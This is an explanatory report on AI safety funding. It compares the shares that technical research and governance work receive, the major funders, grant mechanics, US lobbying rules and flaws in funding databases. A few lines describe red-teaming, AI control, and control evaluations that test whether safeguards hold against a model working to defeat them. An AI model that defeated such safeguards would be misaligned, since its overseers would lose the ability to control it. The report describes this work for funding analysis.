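# How AI safety funding and talent divide between technical research and governance work

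## What counts as technical work, what counts as governance work, and who pays for them?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, whether through misuse or through loss of human control. It divides broadly into technical work, which tries to make the systems themselves safer, and governance work, which deals with the laws, policies and institutions around them. Foundations and wealthy individuals put hundreds of millions of dollars a year into the field.

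Funders watch how money and staff divide between technical and governance work because, other things equal, an extra dollar does more where there is less funding. People choosing careers face the same question about their time. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of the field (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), suggests in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that most of the activities that would help may have no significant project behind them. Its examples of gaps include both governance work, such as policy advice in neglected countries, and technical work, such as software to secure AI development. But funders can't decide from the ratio alone, since one side may be small because they have overlooked it or because it has few good projects to fund.

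### Technical work, governance work and field-building

Technical work is research and engineering that aims to make AI systems safer, or easier to understand, test and oversee. Interpretability researchers, for example, study the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to work out what they represent. Red-teamers look for inputs that make a model do what its developers tried to prevent. Both jobs fit the 21 research areas in Coefficient Giving's 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research, a public call for grant applications with about $40 million available over five months. The call also covered theory, such as ways to estimate how often a model will do something terrible when that happens too rarely to measure by sampling.

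Governance work is research, advice, advocacy and institution-building on the rules, policies and agreements that govern AI. It includes both studying which rules would help and getting them adopted. A legislative adviser who briefs lawmakers on an AI bill does governance work, as does a lawyer who studies whether liability law would apply to a developer whose model helped someone commit a crime. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* uses a similarly broad definition, which includes norms, politics and institutions and explicitly extends beyond governments. "Policy work" is the part of governance work aimed at governments, so persuading AI companies to report their accidents voluntarily is governance work but not policy work.

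Field-building, which funders often call capacity-building, brings people into either kind of work through training, fellowships, events and career support. Typical jobs are running a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, or advising mid-career engineers and civil servants who want to switch careers. The listing *Capacity-building grants for AI risk* invites applications from technical alignment, governance, information security and economics, and a course that serves all of these fields is hard to classify as technical or governance work.

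Some work sits awkwardly on the border:

- Evaluations, which test what an AI model can do or tends to do, use technical methods, but Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance included them, while its technical call asked for "control evaluations" that check whether safeguards would hold against a model working to defeat them.
- Technical governance is engineering in the service of a policy, such as a way for inspectors to check what a developer is doing without learning its secrets.
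- AI security includes guarding a model's weights (the learned numbers that amount to the model itself) against thieves, and it too appeared in the governance call, yet Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, has security in one total with technical safety and field-building.
- Forecasting of AI progress counted as strategic analysis, and so as governance, in Coefficient Giving's call, but *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* has it as a supporting field next to field-building.

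Two careful people who sort these cases differently can get quite different totals out of the same grants.

### The governance share

The governance share is governance divided by governance plus technical:

governance share = governance / (governance + technical)

Suppose a field has 300 technical staff and 100 governance staff, counted in full-time equivalents (FTE), where two half-time people count as one. The governance share is 100 / (100 + 300), or 25%. This calculation excludes field-building, so adding 50 people who run fellowships would leave the share at 25%. Reclassifying 40 technical staff who run evaluations as governance staff would raise the share to 35%, even though their work hadn't changed.

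The formula also works for dollars and organizations. Governance can grow quickly even as its share falls. If the same field grew to 900 technical and 200 governance staff, governance would have doubled, but its share would have dropped to about 18%.

### How a grant works

Projects get funding by application or by invitation. In Coefficient Giving's governance call, which used applications, applicants spent up to an hour on a short expression of interest and usually heard back within three weeks. Those who passed this stage wrote a full proposal, which took two to six hours, and waited up to three more weeks to learn whether a staff member would investigate the grant. If so, the investigator worked through the plan and budget with the applicant before any decision.

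That call closed in January 2026 because Coefficient Giving wanted more of its staff to look for gaps themselves. Under the invitation route, staff approach an organization they already think well of, or help to start one that doesn't exist yet. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes Coefficient Giving's grantmaking as a mix of incoming proposals, renewals for past grantees, and new organizations created to fill a gap. Invited grants can be quick. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Published calls are therefore better evidence of what a funder asked for than of what it funded.

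A commitment is money a funder has promised, often for several years, and it can be much larger than the amount paid out so far. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Counting both grants in full in 2026 gives a total of more than $138 million for that year, while spreading them evenly over their terms gives about $58 million in each of the first two years. Both methods are valid, but only the first makes funding appear to rise sharply in 2026 and fall in 2027.

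Grants also go through a legal step. Coefficient Giving explains that the company employing most of its staff generally doesn't pay grants itself. It recommends them to another body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which does its own checks. An earlier account from Open Philanthropy put this stage at around a month, and at three to six months or more for complicated grants. Coefficient Giving's *Public Frequently Asked Questions Institutions* puts the approval rate for recommended grants at over 99%. A commitment is therefore good evidence that money will arrive, but not of when.

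General support is a grant that an organization may spend on anything it does. Funders tend to reserve it for groups with a track record. These grants aren't labeled as technical or governance funding, so if a group does both, anyone classifying the grant has to guess the split. Open Philanthropy once published estimates for 37 grants that it had made at least partly for governance reasons, sorting them by whether governance received under 35%, 35–90% or over 90% of the benefit. Fifteen fell below the 90% line, including an early grant to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy called its fractions "just guesses".

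Regranting means giving money to a fund or a person who then gives it to others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), for instance, lets around 40 people each approve fast grants from a budget of roughly $400,000–500,000. Regranting can cause funding totals to count the same money twice. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from the grantmaking platform Manifund, a fund called AISTOF made 17 grants worth $1.75 million through the platform in 2025. That money can appear in the totals for both AISTOF and Manifund.

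### What US charity law allows

US tax law complicates funding for governance work in a way it mostly doesn't for technical work, because governance work can include lobbying. Donors can deduct gifts to charities, known as 501(c)(3) organizations, from their taxable income, but in exchange the charities may lobby only a little. Donors generally can't deduct gifts to social welfare organizations, known as 501(c)(4)s, but the IRS lets these groups make lobbying their primary activity.

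By default, the IRS sets no fixed limit on a charity's lobbying and looks at all the circumstances, including the time and money the charity devotes to it. Most charities can choose a numerical test instead. Under the limits in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity may spend 20% of its first $500,000 on lobbying and a shrinking fraction of the rest, up to $1 million a year. A think tank with a $2 million budget could therefore spend $250,000. A charity reaches the cap at a budget of $17 million, and larger charities can't spend any more than that. Private foundations, the usual way for one family to give away its fortune, can't use this test and generally owe a 20% tax on any lobbying expenditure.

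"Lobbying" here has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech: trying to influence legislation by contacting legislators or urging the public to contact them. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a report for the US Congress, lists activities that generally don't count as lobbying: nonpartisan research, testimony that a legislature has officially requested, and approaches to executive agencies about anything other than legislation. The IRS also lets charities hold educational meetings on policy questions. A charity can therefore do nearly all governance research and a fair amount of policy work, but a campaign to pass a particular bill needs the other kind of organization and often the other kind of money.

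The two forms can work side by side. Chung recounts a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the lobbying limit and pointed out that a lobbying group could run a separate charity for its other activities. Public filings show little about who funds either form, since only private foundations have to publicly disclose their donors' names. Estimates of who pays for what therefore rely heavily on the lists that funders choose to publish.

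### The main funders

The table gives yearly totals from Manifund's bulletin as of November 1, 2026, in millions of US dollars. All are estimates, and the 2026 column is a forecast for the full year.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Spends mainly the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
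| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors, with some funds of its own | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit with an interest in AI misuse and cooperation between AI systems | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | UK-based pooled fund for work in Europe and Asia | no figure | 100 |
| SFF | Organizes grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for several donors, new in 2026 | 0 | 45 |
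| AISTOF | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation for academic science | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organization that now also makes small grants | about 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Grant program of the German investor Jan Beckers's foundation | no figure | about 10 |
| Manifund | Open platform where donors and regrantors pick projects | 6 | 8 |
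| Transformative AI Fund | Early-stage grants; successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 |

The funding figures add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. These totals count some money twice and leave out government programs and most company money, so they indicate only the rough scale of funding.

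The figures in these rows also differ greatly in reliability. SFF's 2026 figure is among the most reliable because it comes from a published list of recommended grants. Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure adds up two public lists that keep changing, one of which shrank from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is much less certain. In June 2026 the foundation was finalizing a little over $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", and by November it had not named the recipients. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring materials that it has since taken down. Coefficient Giving is clearly the largest funder, but the order just below it could easily change.

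Six of the thirteen funders accept general applications: SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. Together they account for about 8% of the money expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving also takes some applications through its themed calls, but most of the money comes from funders who seek out grantees themselves, so their judgment about what work is missing strongly affects how the field divides between technical research and governance.

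## How have grants across the field divided since 2023?

The public lists that cover several funders don't show how grants divided between technical and governance work in 2024, 2025 or 2026, though total AI safety funding is much better documented. For 2023, a usable pair of figures gives a governance share of about 43%, but those figures probably cover only Open Philanthropy, and they leave out two very large governance grants.

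### Where the 43% comes from

The pair belongs to a 2026 history of the field, a database of 323 dated events between 2005 and June 2026, including foundings, papers, public statements and grants. The compiler gave each event a year, an actor, a research direction and a source. The itemized grants total $763.6 million.

Many of the 79 entries counted as "itemized grants" are actually a fund's total for a year or the announced budget of a government program. SFF's $144 million, for example, consists of six annual totals. This is why the entries, which add up to $763.6 million, average nearly $10 million each. Government programs account for about 44% of the money.

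The overall total is a poor guide to the balance between technical and governance work, because more than half of the money is in two other groups. Field-building is the largest category, at $326 million, partly because the compiler put the UK government's AI taskforce there. Another $84 million has no specific research direction.

The history also has a much smaller yearly series for governance, which is more useful. It starts at $0.4 million in 2018 and reaches $1.5 million in 2020. The totals for the next three years are $3.6 million, $10.3 million and $18.4 million. The matching figure for technical safety in 2023 is $24.6 million, so:

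governance share in 2023 = 18.4 / (18.4 + 24.6) = 18.4 / 43.0 ≈ 43%

### Whose money the series covers

A total of $43.0 million is too small for the whole field in 2023, because SFF alone gave $42.3 million that year in the same database. An independent overview of AI safety funding, last updated in January 2025, has lower figures for SFF but also implies a larger total. It estimates that in 2023 Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety, SFF about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund (the small-grants fund that the Transformative AI Fund replaced) about $4.3 million. Together, the three philanthropic funders gave about $80 million, or up to $3 million less after removing what Open Philanthropy gave to the Long-Term Future Fund. Government and company funding would add to this.

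However, the series is close to Open Philanthropy's $46 million. For Open Philanthropy's giving up to 2023, the compiler used yearly totals and subcategory breakdowns from a community database of donations. The governance and technical figures look like two of those subcategories. The remaining $3 million could be field-building, or the two authors may have defined AI safety slightly differently. The compiler doesn't label the series as one funder's, so the link to Open Philanthropy is an inference. But even if the series includes a few grants from other funders, it leaves out most of what they gave in 2023.

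The 43% could be far from the true governance share for the three philanthropic funders, because neither source splits the $34.3 million from SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund between technical and governance work. If the $43.0 million is all Open Philanthropy's, the three funders gave $77.3 million in total. The governance share would then be 24% (18.4 / 77.3) if all of the $34.3 million went to technical work, and 68% (52.7 / 77.3) if it all went to governance. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is too wide to show which kind of work received more.

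### The missing CSET grants

The compiler claims that governance money rose roughly 46-fold in five years, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million. Because the starting figure is so small, a minor omission would change that multiple a lot. If the series missed one $1 million grant in 2018, the increase would be about 13-fold.

It missed some far larger grants in later years, which went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that Open Philanthropy helped create. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records an award of $55 million over five years in January 2019. The compiler knew about this grant and called it the largest governance grant of its period, but the published series skips 2019.

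The second large grant, made in August 2021, was worth $38.92 million over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. The series has $3.6 million for all governance work in 2021, so it can't include this grant. Good Ventures also mentions an award to CSET in January 2021.

CSET may have been left out because someone classified it as a security think tank and not as an AI organization. It studies emerging technologies in general, so counting every dollar as AI governance would slightly overstate governance funding. Leaving it out altogether is harder to defend, because Open Philanthropy placed the August 2021 grant in its focus area for risks from advanced AI and intended the money particularly for CSET's work on security and AI.

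The table shows the series with the January 2019 and August 2021 grants added back. Amounts are in millions of dollars. The last column divides each grant evenly over its term, starting in the month of the award.

| Year | Governance money as published | With CSET counted in full when awarded | With CSET spread over the grant terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2019 | no figure | at least 55 | at least 11 |
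| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| 2021 | 3.6 | 42.5 | 20.0 |
| 2022 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 34.3 |
| 2023 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 42.4 |

The steady climb in the published series is misleading however the CSET grants are counted. If they count in full when awarded, governance funding peaked in 2019 and was a third as large in 2023. If they are spread over the years they cover, funding grew every year from 2020 and was 3.4 times as large by 2023. Spreading them better reflects what governance organizations could spend, but the correction is partial because any other multi-year grants in the series still count entirely in the year of the award. Measured from 2018, the spread-out series rises about 106-fold, but nearly all of that reflects the tiny starting figure and CSET's launch.

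The 43% governance share is just as sensitive to how multi-year grants are counted. Spreading the two CSET grants evenly over their terms would add about $24 million to 2023 and raise the share to 63% ($42.4 million of $67.0 million). That isn't a better estimate, because technical grants would need the same treatment. For example, Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant to CHAI, an AI safety center at Berkeley, was worth $11 million over five years, so it would add about $2 million to the technical side in 2023. The correction can't be completed without a full list of multi-year grants, but whether governance or technical work looks larger in Open Philanthropy's 2023 giving can depend on how one counts two grants to a single think tank.

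### ChatGPT and the growth of governance funding

The compiler links the growth of governance money to ChatGPT, which brought AI to the attention of politicians and the public. The timing fits only partly. In the published series, governance money almost tripled between 2021 and 2022, but OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022, when nearly all of that year's grants would already have been made. Governance money rose by a further 79% in 2023.

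ChatGPT can't have started the growth, but it could account for some of the 2023 increase, which was larger in dollars than the 2022 increase ($8.1 million against $6.7 million). The compiler also warns that the explanations given for the data are interpretations and open to dispute.

### Funding before 2023, and the FTX collapse

The January 2025 overview is the best source here for the size of the field before and during this period. It defines AI safety as research aimed at the risks of advanced AI, leaving out topics such as fairness, privacy and the effects on jobs. Most of its figures come from the grant databases of the main funds. To avoid double counting, it excludes Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund from Open Philanthropy's total.

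In the resulting chart, funding from the major funds grew by an average of about $13 million a year. The overview mentions organizations that do governance work, including CSET, but it combines each funder's AI safety grants into one total, so it doesn't show the split between technical research and governance for any year.

Some older estimates show how much funding totals depend on whether one counts commitments or spending. One estimate put all spending on AI safety in 2017 at about $9 million, yet Open Philanthropy made a $30 million grant to OpenAI in March of that year. Another put spending in 2019 at about $40 million, which is less than the CSET grant awarded that January.

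The overview's chart also leaves out a $665 million cryptocurrency gift in 2021 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and makes grants. The gift was several times larger than anything else in the data, so including it in 2021 would hide every other change.

The largest sudden loss of funding in the period was the collapse of the FTX Future Fund. The fund launched in February 2022 with money from people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and quickly became an important source of grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11 that year, and the fund shut down. Many recipients paid after August 11 had to return the money in the bankruptcy process.

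Estimates of what the fund gave to AI safety differ:

- The 2026 history counts $18.7 million in grants that it can attribute by name.
- The January 2025 overview estimates about $32 million between February and August 2022, using the fund's own grant database. Its author warned that this may be too high if some grants were never paid.

At the higher figure, the fund gave as much in about six months as SFF gave to AI safety in all of 2023. The 2026 history also compares the $18.7 million with the roughly $160 million pledged at the fund's launch. But the Future Fund supported causes other than AI, so the difference doesn't measure how much AI safety money was never paid.

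Most of the fund's best-known AI grants were technical. It gave $6.6 million to Redwood Research, $5 million to a group called Ought to build an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million to a Cornell mathematician for work on alignment theory. It also gave $250,000 for a survey of when experts expect AI to outperform people. The survey is forecasting work, so it could count as governance.

These are examples that two authors happened to pick, so they can't reliably be used to calculate a share. If the whole fund leaned toward technical work, its collapse would have raised the governance share in 2023 even without any new governance money, though neither source tests this.

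### Trace, the largest database

*Announcing Trace* introduced a much larger collection in August 2026, a public database of grants built by Manifund, whose staff kept running into the same questions about who had raised how much and from whom. At launch, Trace tracked $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003, in more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients. That averages about $620,000 per grant, far below the average in the 2026 history, so Trace is much closer to a list of individual grants.

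Users can look up a funder or a recipient, break the money down by cause area, and download every record. The announcement gives no yearly totals for technical and governance work. Anyone could calculate them from the download, but several weaknesses in the data would affect the results.

First, Manifund says that AI assigned most of the cause tags and that some may be wrong. If half the governance grants had the wrong tag, a total for the whole field would still be roughly right, but governance's share would not. Checking the largest grants by hand before calculating anything would be much safer, since a few of them can decide the result, as the CSET case shows.

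Trace also includes money that isn't broken down into individual grants. For funders that don't publish their giving, Manifund enters a rough estimate and labels it as one. For example, it puts the fund AISTOF's giving at $15 million in 2025 and $25 million in 2026, mostly as lump sums. Trace itemizes only 9% of the $47 million it lists for AISTOF over the fund's lifetime. Lump sums like these are useful for estimating the size of the field, but they can't be sorted into technical and governance work.

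Manifund lists 25 sources, two of which were still only planned in late August 2026. The sources vary in quality and include funders' grant lists, tax filings, recipients' disclosures and an archived copy of the FTX Future Fund's website. Some overlap, so a reliable total depends on matching duplicate records correctly. The Future of Life Institute, for example, appears through both its grant list and its tax filing, and Jaan Tallinn's donations are a separate source from SFF, which he funds.

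Another source is an older donations database whose creator asked Manifund to point out that its data is preliminary and not fully vetted. The 2026 history also used a community donations database, quite possibly the same one, and both projects drew on Open Philanthropy's published grants. Because of this overlap, if Trace and the history gave the same governance share, that would be weaker confirmation than a match between independent sources.

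Finally, Trace includes many grants for animal welfare and other causes because they came with the data from Coefficient Giving and EA Funds. These grants have to be removed before any calculation. That should be easier than separating governance from technical work, since they are unlikely to be mistaken for either.

### What the figures support, year by year

The evidence for 2023 is the 43% figure, probably for Open Philanthropy, and the range of 24% to 68% for the three philanthropic funders together. Public money also arrived that year. The 2026 history associates the new British and American AI safety institutes with the UK government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. But the UK had announced £100 million for its AI taskforce in April, so the summit can't explain that money. No source here connects the summit to a change in how philanthropic funders divided their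 grants.

Sources differ on whether some funders gave more or less in 2024 than in 2023. The 2026 history shows SFF's giving falling from $42.3 million in 2023 to $24.0 million in 2024, while SFF's own chart, as reported by Manifund, shows it rising from $33 million to $41 million. The two sources may be assigning the same funding rounds to different years. Since yearly totals are this uncertain even for a well-documented fund, a small change in the governance share from one year to the next would mean very little.

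Evaluations make the problem worse in 2024 and 2025. The 2026 history contains about $96.7 million in grants and budgets for evaluations, nearly all from those two years and most from national AI safety institutes. That is more than twice the $43.0 million in the 2023 series. The compiler counts evaluations as technical work, but these institutes also help governments oversee AI, and counting their budgets as governance instead could reverse the balance.

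The same history also lists 82 events other than grants between 2024 and June 2026, 26 of them in governance. That proportion can't substitute for a funding share, because a summit and a research paper each count as one event whatever they cost, and the compiler searched recent years more thoroughly than earlier ones.

The main change in 2025 was the amount of money. The total in Manifund's bulletin, about $566 million, is seven times the $80 million for 2023, but the bulletin covers more funders. In a fairer comparison, limited to Coefficient Giving, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund in both years, the total rose to about $445 million, or $360 million without Coefficient Giving's second fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks more broadly. That is 4.5 to 5.5 times as much as in 2023.

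With that much growth, governance could have received more money even if its share fell sharply. Coefficient Giving's main AI fund lists $324.3 million of grants for 2025. Governance would have to be less than 6% of that to fall below the $18.4 million in the 2023 series.

The 2026 figures are larger again, at an expected $1.85 billion, but they are even less useful for calculating a share. The 2026 history has no grant totals for the year, and the bulletin's forecast doesn't separate technical from governance work. Coefficient Giving's public database is also incomplete. Manifund found that it was missing a $160 million grant to an organization called Resolution, as well as the 2026 grants to Redwood Research and Jacob Tsimerman's institute. These grants total at least $240 million, about as much as the $240.6 million that Coefficient Giving's main AI fund listed for 2026 by November 1.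 Redwood is a technical laboratory, so leaving out its grant would by itself make the governance share look higher than it is.

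## How has the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, divided its money?

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money counted in Manifund's bulletin for 2025, so its choices affect the balance between technical and governance work more than any other funder's. Its yearly totals for AI don't separate the two, but the 2025 figures it has published for its technical and governance teams are nearly equal.

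### How the teams divide the work

Several teams at Coefficient Giving make AI grants:

- Peter Favaloro leads the technical safety team.
- Luke Muehlhauser leads the AI governance and international policy team.
- A US AI policy team has been forming under Caleb Watney since July 2026.
- The capacity-building team pays for field-building, for other catastrophic risks as well as AI.
- The short-timelines team, under Claire Zabel, looks for projects that would matter most if AI transforms society within a few years. Besides making grants, it can do its own research, recruit founders and work with companies.

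Muehlhauser's team also handled US policy until Watney, co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, took over. The team may still make some US grants, but Coefficient Giving hopes Watney will eventually be responsible for all of them (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). Any figure for late 2026 that covers only Muehlhauser's team will therefore understate governance work.

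The governance team's grants go well beyond policy. *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a Coefficient Giving hiring page from spring 2026, lists field-building, evaluations and ways to verify that countries are keeping an agreement as part of the team's portfolio. The team also handles information security, where past grants have supported Cybench, a test of how well AI models can hack.

The technical team also funds tests. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), put the team's 2024 spending on benchmarks for AI agents at roughly $25 million. The US and UK governments were already using some of these benchmarks to check whether AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or create pandemics. Similar tests can therefore be counted in different teams' totals.

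The governance team is Coefficient Giving's largest AI team by staff, with 11 people in November 2025, according to *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*. The technical team had six, after tripling in a year, and was giving away about $150 million annually. That is about $25 million per person, compared with roughly $13 million on the governance team.

The teams' different ways of finding grants likely explain part of the gap. The technical team grew its giving partly through a large call for applications. Muehlhauser's governance team has moved toward starting new organizations, which *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes as taking far more staff time per dollar. Headcount is a poor guide to how much each team gives, since the governance team had 65% of the two teams' staff but gave away slightly less than the technical team.

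More recent staff figures don't show how many people work on each team. Manifund counted 43 grantmaking staff across Coefficient Giving's AI-focused teams as of November 2026. The governance team said in late 2025 that it aimed to distribute "hundreds of millions of dollars" a year over the coming years, but it didn't give a target for any specific year.

### Yearly totals from 2023 to 2026

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving published three years of totals for its "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding work". The table compares these totals, in millions of dollars, with what the two main teams gave. The technical team's figures come from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), and the governance team's come from the spring 2026 hiring page.

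| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety, security and field-building | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 (expected) |
| Technical team | 46 | 157 | no figure |
| Governance team | no figure | over 140 | no figure |

The total doubled in 2025, and Coefficient Giving expects it to almost triple in 2026. In his March letter, Berger had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time creating organizations that could use more money later. By May, however, Muehlhauser expected around $1 billion of AI grants from Good Ventures alone.

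Much of the increase came in August 2026, when Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. That is about a third of the total expected for the year, so any breakdown of the 2026 grants that stops in July would miss that third and everything committed from September onward.

These totals may also exclude some money. Coefficient Giving has begun to invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and it expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it has no financial stake in companies that its policy grants might affect. Coefficient Giving hasn't said whether the $1 billion for 2026 includes any of these investments.

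The series starts in 2024. For 2023, the nearest figure is the outside estimate of about $46 million for all of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants. The 2024 total of $168 million is more than three times that, but giving may not have grown that much, because the estimate may leave out field-building or security grants that the 2024 total includes. The technical team alone also gave $46 million in 2024, but the match is a coincidence.

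### Why the published figures disagree

Figures for 2024 range from $28 million to $168 million, mainly because they cover different work:

- About $28 million is an outside count of technical grants for part of the year.
- Roughly $50 million is Berger's estimate, from March 2025, of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical research over the full year.
- $46 million is the technical team's total in Berger's letter a year later. It is probably the same quantity with less rounding.
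- $168 million adds security, field-building and possibly governance.

Mixing these figures can badly distort the trend. Comparing the $28 million with 2025's $351 million makes giving appear to have risen more than 12-fold, but the technical team's giving rose 3.4-fold and the wider total rose 2.1-fold.

The figures for 2025 also conflict. Coefficient Giving's public list for its main AI fund has 189 grants worth $324.3 million, an average of $1.7 million each. When Coefficient Giving named the program "Navigating Transformative AI", it said the fund covers technical research, governance and capacity-building. The list's total is therefore smaller than the $351 million, even though it covers at least as many kinds of work.

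The list is clearly incomplete. According to Berger's letter, the technical team alone made more than 200 grants in 2025, more than the list shows for all AI work. One reason is that the database generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors gave over $200 million across all causes through Coefficient Giving in 2025, and some of that may have gone to AI.

80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from August 2026, gives a higher figure of over $400 million for Coefficient Giving's AI safety spending in 2025. The author got the number privately from Coefficient Giving, which is the main funder of 80,000 Hours. It is close to Manifund's $409 million, which includes Coefficient Giving's second fund, but without a breakdown, it's impossible to tell whether the two totals include the same grants.

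### Does the $351 million include governance?

If the $351 million includes governance, it covers roughly all of Coefficient Giving's AI work in 2025. If it doesn't, the total could be as high as $491 million.

The wording suggests that governance is excluded. Coefficient Giving normally lists governance and policy as a separate part of its AI program, but the September post has "security" where governance would usually go. The post also names no grants to US policy organizations. But one of its main examples of growth is a grant to Epoch AI that Muehlhauser helped recommend, and it mentions Watney's hiring as part of the same expansion.

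The $351 million total is unlikely to exclude all of the governance team's grants. If it did, field-building and other projects would have to account for the $194 million that remains after subtracting the technical team's $157 million. But the two public lists total $409 million, and only about $112 million of that was given outside the two teams.

The missing $82 million could be security grants made by the governance team. Security would then account for more than half of the team's giving, though Berger admitted in March 2025 that Coefficient Giving had been too slow to hire dedicated staff in that area. Grants missing from the public lists could also explain some of the gap.

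Full inclusion also has a problem. If all AI work came to $351 million, then the "over $400 million" figure given to 80,000 Hours must include at least $49 million for something else, such as general work on catastrophic risks.

These numbers would all fit if the $351 million included the governance team's grants for security, evaluations and field-building but left out its policy work. If the policy work came to $60 million, for example, total AI giving would be $411 million. The $351 million would then include $157 million from the technical team, $80 million from the governance team and $114 million from everyone else, close to what the public lists suggest.

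That is only a guess, since Coefficient Giving hasn't defined the category. In November 2025, it expected to give over $500 million that year to AI, biosecurity, capacity-building and forecasting together, but subtracting the $65 million that biosecurity received leaves at least $435 million, which fits all three readings. So neither the $351 million nor the $1 billion for 2026 can be used to calculate a governance share.

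### The largest recent grants

Individual grants are easier to classify than yearly totals. The table lists some of the largest from 2025 and 2026, along with smaller governance grants with published terms. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the yearly average assumes even spending over each grant's term.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Term | Average per year | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
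| Resolution | 2026 | 160 | not published | – | Technical |
| Redwood Research | 2026 | over 70 | 2 years | over 35 | Technical |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 68 | 3 years | 22.7 | Governance (tracking AI progress) |
| Redwood Research | November 2025 | 36 | not published | – | Technical |
| FAR.AI | September 2025 | 28.7 | 3 years | 9.6 | Mostly technical |
| BlueDot Impact | 2025 | 25.6 | 3 years | 8.5 | Field-building |
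| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | April 2025 | 11.5 | 2 years | 5.8 | Governance |
| RAND | September 2025 | 10 | 3 years | 3.3 | Governance (evaluations) |

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever is $160 million to Resolution, a new organization led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. The grant funds rigorous alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) on a larger scale than before. The amount is slightly more than the technical team's total giving in 2025.

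Redwood Research, an established grantee, works on AI control (safeguards that hold even against an uncooperative model). Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that Redwood received a $36 million grant in November 2025. Less than a year later, Coefficient Giving's staff recommended over $70 million more to expand Redwood. If the second grant is entirely new money, its commitments to Redwood total at least $106 million within a year.

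The largest recent grant that can reasonably count as governance is $68 million to Epoch AI. It will roughly triple Epoch's capacity, expand its work on benchmarks and data, and add research on the economics of AI. The grant is more than twice what Coefficient Giving gave Epoch over the previous four years. But Epoch publishes information about AI and doesn't campaign for particular laws, so the grant wouldn't count if governance were defined as policy advice and advocacy.

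Coefficient Giving's grant to FAR.AI covers several kinds of work. Longterm Wiki (2026), a site that copies Coefficient Giving's grant records, lists it as $28,675,000 over three years for both research and field-building. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes plans to expand from 15 researchers to more than 30, create a technical governance division, offer fellowships to at least 20 people a year and hold more workshops. Counting the whole grant as technical research overstates that side, but no published budget shows how the money is divided. FAR.AI named five principal supporters for the year, though Coefficient Giving's grant could account for up to 96% of the $30 million.

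The 2025 governance grants with published entries are much smaller. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025) records $11.5 million in general support for the think tank, which works on AI policy and standards, the governance of computing power, and international agreements. The research organization RAND received $10 million for Canary, a project that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities and shares the results with policymakers. Longterm Wiki's *RAND* entry credits Trevor Levin of the governance team with recommending the grant, but the work is technical, so it could reasonably be counted as either governance or technical research.

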